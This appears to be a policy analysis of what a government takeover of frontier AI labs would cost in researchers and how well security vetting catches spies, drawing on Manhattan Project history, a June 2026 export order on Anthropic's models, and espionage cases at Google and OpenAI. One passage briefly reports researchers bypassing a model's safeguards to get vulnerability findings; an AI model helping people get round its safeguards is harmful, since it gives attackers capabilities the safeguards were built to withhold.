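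Qian applied for US citizenship in 1949. In June 1950 FBI agents questioned him about Communist meetings he had allegedly attended in the 1930s, and the Army revoked his clearance. He denied having been a party member. He could no longer do much of his research, so he decided to go back to China, but customs officers seized his papers and immigration officers detained him for about two weeks. The government then ordered his deportation but also forbade him to leave, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. It never charged him with espionage. He remained in Los Angeles under surveillance until September 1955, when the United States let him go during negotiations over Americans held in China.

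The following year China put Qian in charge of its new missile research academy. He did not build the country's missile program alone, though people often call him its father. The Soviet Union supplied missiles, blueprints and advisers, and the first ballistic missile made in China, which flew in November 1960, was a copy of a Soviet one. The Soviet advisers had left by then. China's first attempt at its own design crashed in 1962, and an improved version flew in 1964. Several of the senior engineers, including Ren Xinmin and Tu Shou'e, had also studied in the United States and gone home before Qian.

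Qian had been away from secret American work for five years, so he probably brought few current secrets. But he could judge which projects to attempt and train engineers who had never seen a rocket, and he had enough prestige to win the support of China's leaders. China would very likely have built ballistic missiles without him, given Soviet help and the priority its leaders gave the work. It would probably have taken longer, but nobody can say by how much. His detention may have protected some American secrets, but China still gained an experienced leader whom the United States had trained.

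### How an AI project would differ

Most Manhattan Project staff were loyal to a country fighting a world war, and many of the foreigners had fled the governments it was fighting. The project's own history gives patriotism and "loyalty to the fighting men" as the main reasons for secrecy, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Investigators still looked into more than 1,500 leaks, but traced most to carelessness or ignorance. A peacetime AI project could not count on the same common purpose, especially from researchers whose home country was the rival.

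Scientists in the 1940s also had few other places to do this work. Condon could return to Westinghouse, but Westinghouse was not building a bomb. The Army could also draft people. It inducted some of the Berkeley suspects into harmless assignments where officers could watch them, and it formed a special detachment partly to keep laboratory employees who had been drafted. Today, an AI researcher who dislikes the rules can join another company or move abroad. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would rather work at a startup than move to rural North Dakota.

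Los Alamos was a fenced town in the mountains. From December 1943, censors read all personal mail. Residents could not have visitors at first, and they needed permission to take vacations. Even these restrictions did not stop Fuchs from meeting his Soviet courier in Santa Fe, and few AI researchers would accept living under them for years.

The largest difference between the Manhattan Project and an AI project is how much a rival can do with stolen secrets. After Fuchs gave the Soviets the bomb's design, they still needed uranium, reactors and factories, and they did not test a weapon until August 1949. Someone who received stolen model weights would need only enough computers to run them. Algorithmic secrets are more like what Fuchs knew about enrichment, because they can help a rival avoid expensive mistakes, but the rival must still train a model.

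## How many researchers would leave or be shut out, and what would be lost?

On plausible assumptions, a takeover would remove about 30% to 75% of a lab's researchers from its classified work, with a middle estimate of a little under half.

The project would lose four groups of researchers. The citizenship rule would shut out non-citizens, and officials would refuse to clear some citizens. Other citizens would get a clearance and then resign over pay, secrecy, a move to a remote site, or objections to military work. A fourth group would accept these conditions but leave because the colleagues they had come to work with were gone.

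The law and the vetting process determine how many researchers are shut out, while the number who resign depends on personal decisions, about which there is much less evidence. The closest precedent is from June 2026, when the government briefly cut off one lab's foreign staff from the lab's newest models.

### The June 2026 order

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organizations for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. An administration official said that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

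Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department on June 12. It required the company to get a license before giving either of two models to any foreign person in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

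Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available, and its foreign employees could presumably keep working with those. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding and argued that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities.

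Sources differ on whether the order covered employees with green cards. Anthropic said it applied to every "foreign national", a term that normally includes them. Mayer Brown used the term "foreign person", which excludes them, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* also reported that green-card holders were exempt. If they were exempt, the order shut out fewer people than a citizenship rule would.

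Mayer Brown notes that before this order, Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if the user did not receive the underlying technology or code. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. If its reading of the law is right, the government can bar foreign persons from accessing a lab's models without owning the lab or classifying anything.

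Staff at Anthropic were confused about the reasons for the US order, and one asked, "Does anyone know what to believe?" Managers' explanations changed several times, according to New York Times reporting relayed in NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*. Some employees first heard that the problem was foreign companies getting access to the models, and others later heard about a serious security flaw.

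On June 26, Lutnick eased the restrictions on Mythos 5 but left those on Fable 5 in place. Anthropic could now give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). For four days, Anthropic's foreign staff could therefore legally use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5, the version designed for the public.

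Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30. Lutnick's letter that day specifically covered deemed exports, which include access by foreign staff, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. The order had barred the company's foreign staff from Mythos 5 for two weeks and from Fable 5 for 18 days.

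Before the Anthropic order, officials had considered a broader ban that would have kept foreign employees at all US labs from frontier models, but they dropped it from a June executive order after companies objected, according to reporting by The Information that Just Security cites. But a week before the Anthropic order, the president directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form security partnerships with AI companies, which could include help with vetting their staff.

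Other labs took the order as a warning. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told employees the company had argued forcefully to the government that leading in AI requires hiring the best people from anywhere, according to The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), which also relies on The Information.

### Whether the order drove anyone away

There appears to be no public evidence that anyone resigned over the order or that it set back a particular research project. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) discusses safeguards and future cooperation with the government but does not mention any effect on staff. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reports the AI critic Gary Marcus's prediction that the order would convince many Chinese-born researchers at American labs to return to China, but this does not seem to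 have happened.

This is only weak evidence about a takeover. The ban lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic was openly trying to end it. The company had just filed confidentially to go public, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, so employees with stock had a strong reason to wait. They would have less reason to wait under a permanent ban. If the government bought the company, it might pay employees for their shares immediately, and the richest of them could then afford to quit.

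Objections to military work could matter more at some labs than at others. Anthropic had tried to stop the Pentagon from using its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and some people may have joined the company because of positions like these. But employees who worry about AI's dangers might prefer government control. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, speculated that some of them would welcome the June order because it might slow AI development.

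### Earlier shocks at universities and weapons laboratories

The China Initiative, a Justice Department program against Chinese economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022, provides more evidence about departures. It led to prosecutions of academics, many of Chinese origin, often for failing to disclose ties to China. In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues used the affiliations on more than 2.3 million scientific papers to find Chinese-origin scientists who had left US institutions for institutions abroad. Departures rose from about 900 in 2010 to about 2,600 in 2021, and the share who went to China rose from 48% to 67%.

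The program can explain only part of this increase. Departures were already rising before 2018, the number of Chinese-origin scientists in the United States was growing, and the pandemic disrupted the last two years of data.

Xie and colleagues also surveyed 1,304 Chinese-origin professors at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. About 45% of those who had held federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more. Frightened professors may have been more likely to respond. Even so, the answers about grants suggest that after a takeover, some researchers may stay in the country but refuse to work with the government.

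Far fewer researchers leave than consider leaving. Sheehan and Zhuang found that 13 of the 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers they studied had left US institutions between 2019 and 2025, or a little over 2% a year. Ten went to China and three to other countries. Few left even though the period included most of the China Initiative, long visa delays and the pandemic. The study did not count moves between American employers as departures, though moving to another American employer would be the easiest way to leave a nationalized lab.

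The main shock at Los Alamos was the case of Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American citizen who worked on nuclear weapons codes. The laboratory fired him in March 1999 during an investigation into Chinese espionage. He faced 59 charges, none of them for espionage, and spent nine months in solitary confinement before pleading guilty to one. The judge apologized to him for how the government had treated him. In 2000, Asian American academic groups urged scientists to boycott jobs at the weapons laboratories. That July, James Glanz reported in the New York Times that Asian and Asian American scientists were avoiding the laboratories, especially Los Alamos.

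The Los Alamos evidence is mainly about recruitment and does not give a reliable rate of resignations. The effect of Lee's case is also hard to separate from the effects of the boycott and the new polygraph tests that the laboratories introduced around the same time. But the evidence does show that citizens with clearances can feel targeted because of their origins. Naturalized researchers in an AI project could feel the same way, even after passing every check.

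Neither case closely matches a takeover. The professors feared prosecution but could legally continue their research, and many had tenure. Staff at Los Alamos had chosen secret work in a remote town. AI researchers did not choose secret work, and other companies would compete to hire them, so they could resign at a higher rate. But they are paid far more than professors, and few other employers could offer them as much computing power.

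### Where the leavers could go

Most researchers who left would probably look first for another American employer. If the government took over only one lab, competing labs would quickly hire many of the researchers it excluded, and the country would lose little of their work. If the government took over every frontier lab, excluded researchers could still work for chipmakers, robotics companies, universities and ordinary software firms, but they could no longer train frontier models in the United States.

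Foreign researchers on work visas would have less time to decide what to do than green-card holders, who can take as long as they like. Someone who loses an H-1B job generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change to another immigration status or leave the country. A lab could avoid forcing people abroad by giving them unclassified work, at least while they looked for another job.

Replacing them from overseas would be harder than it was a few years ago. According to Stanford HAI's yearly index of AI trends, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 89% between 2017 and 2025, including an 80% drop in the last year. The accompanying chart shows arrivals minus departures, so the 89% may describe that balance rather than arrivals alone. More researchers were still entering the country than leaving it (Fortune, 2026).

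Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* (2025) reports that the data company Zeki found a worse balance, with as many top AI specialists leaving the United States as arriving. Zeki tracked about 800,000 people who work in AI in 115 countries, but its data exclude China, so they are a poor guide to movement between the two main rivals.

Allied countries would be an obvious choice for researchers who wanted to keep building large models. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Mistral builds models in Paris. But so far most allies have struggled to keep their own talent. NSDPI's *Artificial Intelligence Knowledge Supply Chain*, a University of Virginia study, found that Saudi Arabia and South Korea were the only US allies among the top 36 countries for AI research not losing more researchers than they gained. A takeover might change this by closing American labs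 to allies' graduates. Allied governments might also spend more on their own labs. The State of AI cites a Korea Times report that several renewed calls for independence in AI after losing access to Anthropic's models in June.

China would mainly attract people who grew up there. Thousands of Chinese scientists across all fields are already leaving the US to go home, according to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026). Its *‘Very difficult moment’ prompts flight of US scientists to China* (2025) cites a CNN count of at least 85 established or rising scientists, from all fields, who had left US posts for full-time jobs at Chinese institutions since the start of 2024, more than half of them in 2025.

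In June 2026, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution examined the 356 researchers named on the Chinese lab DeepSeek's seven main papers. Eighty had worked or studied at a US institution, and most of them were now in China. These 80 were also the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each. Of all the researchers in the study who had moved between countries, 70.3% had ended up in China.

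Sheehan and Zhuang's study is a better guide to how many Chinese researchers would leave than Johnston and Zegart's DeepSeek study. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people in America and found that only 10% went to China in six years. Johnston and Zegart started with people who had worked on a Chinese company's papers, so they were bound to find many who had returned, and their 70% figure does not measure the share of Chinese researchers in America who go home. Their study is more useful for showing how much returnees can contribute.

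Researchers without ties to China seldom move there, despite a new Chinese visa for scientists and generous research grants. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one had gone the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. Conditions inside Chinese labs may deter some people. Chinese companies have asked leading AI engineers to hand over their passports, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, so a researcher who left the United States to avoid security rules could face stricter ones in China.

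### A team of 1,000 after a takeover

Suppose 40% of a team of 1,000 are non-citizens and lose access to classified work, leaving 600 citizens. If officials refuse to clear 5% of the citizens (30 people) and 10% of the remaining 570 then resign (57 people), the team ends up with 513.

The 40% is close to the middle of the estimates for the share of researchers who could be cleared, which range from 25% to 56%. The other two rates are guesses. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

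| Assumption | Favorable value | Team left | Unfavorable value | Team left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-citizens | 25% | 641 | 56% | 376 |
| Citizens refused | 2% | 529 | 23% | 416 |
| Cleared staff who resign | 3% | 553 | 30% | 399 |
| All three together | | 713 | | 237 |

The 23% refusal rate comes from the low estimate in the same earlier calculation, which assumed strict treatment of naturalized citizens. The 3% resignation rate is a little above the yearly rate at which researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's study left US institutions, and the 30% rate is about half the share of professors in Xie's study who had thought about leaving.

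The non-citizen share makes the most difference over these ranges. If the government dropped the citizenship rule and refused non-citizens at the same 5% rate as citizens, the team would keep 855 people instead of 513. But resignations could matter as much if conditions were bad enough. If half the cleared staff quit, 285 people would remain.

The basic calculation omits cleared researchers who would leave because their colleagues were excluded. In the middle case, the rules exclude 430 people. If one cleared researcher left for every ten excluded, the team would lose another 43 people and fall to 470. If one left for every four excluded, it would fall to about 405. These ratios are illustrative, but researchers who often write papers and train models together are likely to care who else is on the team.

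Some of the excluded people would stay at the company in unclassified jobs. If half of the 430 did, the lab would still employ 728 of its original researchers in the middle case, though only 513 could work on the classified models. The 513 is the count after officials have decided every case. The team would be smaller in the first months unless most citizens got interim clearances.

### When a few people hold the key knowledge

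Headcounts understate the damage if only one or two people understand an important part of the work. Suppose a training process has 100 parts and random departures shrink the team from 1,000 people to 513. If only one person fully understands each part, the project would on average lose all expertise in about 49 parts. That number falls to about 24 with two experts per part, 12 with three, and 3 with five.

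Losses would be concentrated in certain teams. Researchers often recruit people they studied with, so a small team may consist mostly of immigrants from the same country. A citizenship rule could remove most of that team and barely affect another.

A single departure can also help a rival far more than the average one does. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten people in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who went to China, had done a PhD at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2023 he founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models that many American startups now use. Of the other nine, one also founded a company, two took leading roles at large technology firms and five became professors at top Chinese universities.

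Economists disagree about how much losing colleagues reduces the output of the researchers who remain. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) found that after 112 leading life scientists died unexpectedly, their collaborators' quality-adjusted research output fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2012) found no drop in output among scientists who stayed in German university departments after the Nazi government dismissed their Jewish and politically unwelcome colleagues in 1933.

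Both studies are about academics, who can usually continue their own projects when someone leaves. At an AI lab, hundreds of people may depend on the same training run, so losing the person who knows why it keeps failing could delay them all. Labs can sometimes fill a gap by reassigning staff. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its cybersecurity safeguards by transferring them from other teams. But someone who had invented an unpublished training method would be much harder to replace.

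### If AI systems do much of the research

Automation would make the loss of researchers less harmful. A model can write code and run experiments without a security clearance, although the people who read its classified results need one. If AI systems did enough of the work that a project needed only 200 researchers, it could find that many even in the worst case in the table, where 237 remain, though they might not have the skills it needs.

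A simple formula from economics shows how the cost changes. Suppose research progress depends on the number of researchers and the amount of computing power, with exponents that add up to one:

progress = researchers^*a* × computing power^(1 − *a*)

The exponent *a* measures how much progress depends on people. If *a* is 1, progress depends only on people, and cutting the team to 51.3% of its original size reduces progress by 49%. If *a* is 0.5, progress falls by 28%, and if *a* is 0.25, it falls by 15%. Automation would lower *a*, because more of the research would depend on the computers that run the AI systems.

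The formula treats all researchers as interchangeable, which becomes less realistic as the team shrinks. In a heavily automated lab, the remaining people would choose which questions to pursue, notice when the AI systems went wrong and decide whether a new model was safe to use. Losing one of ten such people could do more harm than losing one of a thousand programmers. The government might be able to replace anyone it lost with another cleared expert, but probably not quickly.

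Automation would also make any restriction on foreign staff more severe. In June, Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to its two newest models, but they could still use older ones, and much of their work did not depend on either. In a lab where most research relies on the latest internal model, a foreign researcher without access to it could keep her job but would have little left to do.

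## How well does vetting find spies?

Vetting is good at finding existing problems that have left a trace, but much worse at predicting whom a foreign government will recruit. Because spies are rare, most of the people it flags are innocent.

### What investigators can and cannot find

Debts are the easiest problem to find, because they show up in credit and court records. Undisclosed foreign contacts are harder to find, but other records and interviews may contradict what an applicant wrote on the form. Suppose a researcher lists one trip to Shanghai in the past ten years and border records show six. If she deliberately left out the other five, officials can refuse her a clearance without proving that she met a spy there.

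This kind of check will usually miss a contact that both sides keep on an encrypted app, as well as anything that has not happened yet. An engineer who passes honestly at 28 may be resentful or in debt at 33. State security officers may first visit her father in Shanghai two years after she gets her clearance. Investigators can record that she has a father there, and adjudicators can treat that as a risk, but they cannot know whether officers will visit him.

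Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, long after the agency first cleared him. He passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. In 1989, five years before his arrest, he paid $540,000 in cash for a house. Ana Montes, who like Ames was a US citizen by birth, had already agreed to spy for Cuba when the Defense Intelligence Agency hired her in 1985. She acted out of conviction and took almost no money, so a search for debts or unexplained wealth would have found nothing. The FBI arrested her in 2001.

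### The base-rate problem

Suppose a project has 5,000 staff, of whom 5 are spies. A check catches 80% of spies and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It flags 4 of the 5 spies and about 250 of the 4,995 innocent people. The chance that a flagged person is a spy is

4 / (4 + 250) ≈ 1.6%

or about 1 in 63. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. When spies are this rare, a small error rate among the innocent produces far more flags than the spies do.

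The check is still informative. A flag multiplies the odds that someone is a spy by 16 (80% divided by 5%), from about 1 in 1,000 to 16 in 1,000. But if officials refused everyone it flagged, they would lose about 62 innocent researchers for each spy they kept out, and one spy would still get in. Under the clearance guidelines, officials are supposed to resolve doubts in favor of security, which pushes them toward these refusals. Losing the innocent researchers does little harm if they are easy to replace, but a great deal if some of them are the only people who understand part of a training process.

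Changing the check, or the number of spies, changes the result considerably:

| | Spies flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 4 of 5 | 250 | 1.6% |
| Check that needs stronger evidence (catches 40%, wrongly flags 0.5%) | 2 of 5 | 25 | 7% |
| Two independent checks, counting only people who fail both | 3.2 of 5 (average) | 12 | 20% |
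| Basic check, but with 50 spies | 40 of 50 | 248 | 14% |

The third row looks best, but it works only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes. A credit report and a search of court records will often find the same debt. A log of the files someone opened at work is more likely to add something new.

Nobody has measured the error rates of background investigations, because that would require a list of all the spies, including those never caught. Researchers have studied polygraphs more closely. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council worked through an example of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. If examiners set the test to catch 8 of the spies, about 1,600 innocent people would also fail. If they set it so that only about 40 innocent people failed, 8 of the 10 spies would pass.

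Continuous monitoring repeats the problem every month. If software wrongly flagged a random 5% of innocent staff each month, it would flag about 2,300 of them at least once in a year. To keep the yearly number near 250, its monthly error rate would have to be about 0.4%. In practice, it would probably flag the same people repeatedly, such as those who often visit relatives abroad.

Monitoring can at least catch changes after the first investigation. Since 2017, a government directive has required people with clearances to report foreign travel, close foreign contacts and foreign bank accounts, so officials can compare these reports with other records. They can also respond to an alert with something milder than a refusal, such as asking about a trip, checking which files the person opened, or pausing access to the model weights for a week.

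Someone still has to act on the warnings. In 2022 and early 2023, superiors of Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard airman with a Top Secret clearance, repeatedly caught him looking at intelligence unrelated to his job. They left his access in place while he posted classified documents on the chat service Discord.

### Statistics on caught spies

The Defense Department's personnel-security research center keeps a database of Americans who have spied since 1947. Katherine Herbig's *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008) covers 173 of them, and her 2017 update covers 209, with cases through 2015. In the 2008 study, people who began spying after 1990 were more likely than earlier spies to be naturalized citizens, to have foreign ties and to act from divided loyalties. Two-thirds of the later group volunteered to spy, and 37% had no clearance for classified information.

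Herbig's 209 cases average about three a year. Around four million people have held clearances in recent years, so even if every spy had been cleared, the rate would be less than one known spy per million cleared people per year. The rate at a frontier AI lab could be much higher, because foreign intelligence services would be far more interested in it than in the average cleared office. Herbig counted only American citizens, so the data can't be used to compare them with non-citizens.

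Alex Nowrasteh of the libertarian Cato Institute compared spies by birthplace in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (2021). He identified 1,485 people who spied in the United States between 1990 and 2019, of whom 890 were foreign-born, 583 were native-born and 12 were of unknown origin. He put the yearly chance of being an identified spy at 1 in 2.2 million for the foreign-born and 1 in 13.1 million for the native-born, or about six times as high for the foreign-born.

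The ratio depends heavily on who counts as an immigrant. An average of roughly 34 million immigrants lived in the United States over those 30 years, which makes the 890 cases a yearly rate of about 1 in 1.1 million. That is eleven times the native-born rate, so Nowrasteh probably used a wider count that included temporary visitors. His definition of spying is also broad, covering commercial espionage and related crimes. Mexico is one of the most common birthplaces, which suggests that many cases involved illegal weapons exports rather than stolen secrets. He also groups naturalized citizens with new arrivals, though only the citizens could apply for a clearance.

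Both researchers could count only identified spies. If closer scrutiny of foreign-born scientists led investigators to catch three times as large a share of the spies among them, a true ratio of two would appear as six. There is some evidence of uneven suspicion. In a 2018 study of economic-espionage prosecutions, the legal scholar Andrew Kim found that about a fifth of defendants with Asian names were never proven guilty of a serious crime, roughly twice the share for defendants with Western names. The observed ratio could also be too low, since a trained agent with a false identity is harder to catch than an engineer who emails files to himself.

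### Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. Prosecutors said he began stealing from the company three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was courting him (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He took information about the chips and software in the data centers where Google trains large AI models.

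China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) gives more of the trial evidence. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages to a personal cloud account. While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese startup and then founded another. In late 2023 he applied to a talent program sponsored by Shanghai's government, saying he would help China build internationally competitive computing power.

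In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported that the judge found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble." In October, MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported that the trade-secret convictions stand and that Ding is appealing. That month the State Department imposed sanctions on his startup and four entities linked to a Chinese investment firm. Some news reports on the sanctions still described him as convicted of economic espionage.

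The citizenship rule would have kept Ding out of a classified project. Without that rule, an investigation in 2019 would probably have found that he had family in China, as it would for thousands of other engineers. It could not have found his dealings with the startups, because they began in 2022.

Monitoring would have had a better chance of catching Ding. According to the indictment, he spent about five months in China from October 2022 and met investors there. In December 2023, while he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was at work. If Ding had held a clearance, he would have had to either report the travel and the foreign job offer or hide them. But he had already been copying files for five months before the 2022 trip.

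### Abdulrahman Alfozan

The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan on October 9, 2026, and he is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Alfozan, a Saudi national, had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. Around September 30, staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it two days earlier.

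Cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no permission to enter it. On October 5 he allegedly went in and looked behind the television. He also left a bag in another room that day, and security staff found his wallet and a similar recorder in it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026). The FBI says he used his wife's AI chatbot account to work out how to plant the device (Gioino, *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*, 2026).

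Prosecutors have since said they found dozens of meeting recordings, some with AI-generated transcripts that Alfozan had sorted by date and content. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) also reports their claim that he discussed Saudi AI projects with a member of the Saudi royal family and with ministry officials. According to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026), the royal repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI venture, but Alfozan replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested. A Saudi military official allegedly bought the tickets that Alfozan's wife and son used to leave the country the day after his arrest.

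The arrested OpenAI engineer's lawyers called the allegations "wholly out of character" (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*). They said the family had planned to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia and that he had booked one-way tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation.

Judge Alex Tse first ordered Alfozan held, partly because the Saudi government had offered to pay any amount of bail. On November 24 the judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we’re talking about right now," he said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defense's motion had quoted prosecutors as admitting they had found no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working as a Saudi agent, according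 to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over. The next day they asked a court to put him back in custody, with a hearing due on December 3, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. Reports up to that date mention no charge of espionage or trade-secret theft, and no court has convicted him of anything.

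Like Ding, Alfozan could not have held a clearance when his employer hired him. But he had been a permanent resident since 2020, and his lawyers said he had a citizenship interview scheduled for November 2026. If he had become a citizen and then applied for a clearance, investigators would have asked about his two alleged bank accounts in Saudi Arabia and his contacts there. Disclosing his contact with the royal could well have led to a refusal under the foreign influence guideline, and lying about it would have been a crime. But the only exchange with the royal that Focal News dates took place in May 2026, ten months after OpenAI hired Alfozan, and a check at hiring would have missed the contact if it began that year.

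### The Pentagon's argument about Chinese staff

In March 2026, the Pentagon cited employees' nationality as a security risk when it defended in court its decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in a declaration that the company employed many foreign nationals, including many from China, and that this increased the risk because China's National Intelligence Law might lead them to help Chinese intelligence.

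Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. By the Pentagon's reasoning, if Chinese intelligence asked a Chinese engineer in San Francisco for an unpublished training method, she would be legally required to hand it over and might be punished in China if she refused.

One reply is that the statute adds little, because the danger depends more on where a person's family lives than on which passport she holds. China cannot enforce the law in California, and the engineer would be more frightened by threats to her parents, her property or her next visit home. Chinese officials could make such threats before 2017, and they can also make them to an American citizen with parents in Shanghai. Since China does not allow dual citizenship, the law may no longer bind the engineer once she becomes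 American, but her parents would be just as exposed.

Another reply is that the argument also applies to Anthropic's competitors. Meta's Superintelligence Lab, for example, also hired many researchers born in China. The Pentagon raised the issue during its wider dispute with Anthropic, so it looked to critics like a justification found afterwards. Later in March, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures against the company, finding that they were probably retaliation for its public criticism. Her ruling did not settle whether Chinese staff are a security risk.

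The Pentagon is right that China could pressure Chinese employees, and a lab would be careless to ignore that risk. The risk is a reason to ask all employees about their exposure to foreign governments, but it does not show how many Chinese employees would give in, or that excluding them all would make a lab safe.

### Nationality compared with conduct

In the example of 5,000 staff, screening by birthplace would exclude far more innocent people for each spy than the hypothetical background check. If half the staff are foreign-born and spy at six times the rate of the others, as Nowrasteh's figures suggest, then on average 4.3 of the 5 spies would be foreign-born. Excluding every foreign-born employee would remove those spies along with about 2,496 innocent people, or roughly 580 for each spy, compared with 62 for the background check. With a ratio of eleven instead of six, the figure would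 still be about 545.

A narrower ban, on Chinese nationals only, would do somewhat better. If they were a fifth of the staff and three of the five spies, the ban would exclude 332 innocent people for each spy. A real background check might also be much less accurate than the hypothetical one. Even so, nationality does little to identify the three spies when about a thousand employees share it.

Conduct is a more specific sign, because few engineers upload 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal account, have a colleague scan their badge while they are abroad, or hang around a conference room they have no permission to enter. These signs apply equally to US-born staff, and would have applied to Hall and Greenglass at Los Alamos. But they usually appear only after the theft has begun.

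Careful thieves can also avoid leaving the usual traces. In a separate case from early 2026, the US Department of Justice alleges that an engineer, Samaneh Ghandali, took about 24 photos of a technology company's trade secrets on another defendant's work screen the night before the two flew to Iran. Software that monitors for large downloads would not have detected this, though a rule requiring staff to report travel might have prompted someone to look. The defendants are presumed innocent.

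As evidence, foreign contacts fall between nationality and conduct. Investigators can learn more about a person from them than from a birthplace, and can find them before any theft. Having a mother in Riyadh is common and mostly harmless. Repeated job offers from a royal are unusual enough to ask an engineer about, even though most people who get such offers never steal anything.

These calculations leave out two reasons that nationality is still somewhat useful. American investigators have more trouble checking a life spent abroad, so a clean result means less for someone from Wuhan. A government also has more power over its own citizens, particularly those who plan to return. These reasons justify a closer look at some people and stricter limits on what they can copy, but they don't make a passport good evidence that a particular researcher is a spy.

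### How the labs vet their own staff

The labs have already been building counterintelligence teams while still private. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and in August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, drawing on Financial Times reporting). OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA. The company uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices, and keeps private meeting rooms apart from public ones.

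Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. It says it vets employees strictly, controls their access and monitors for insider risks. In its filing to sell shares, it said that people using false identities had applied for jobs and that it expected more to try. It also warned that governments and competitors could pressure employees after they join. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

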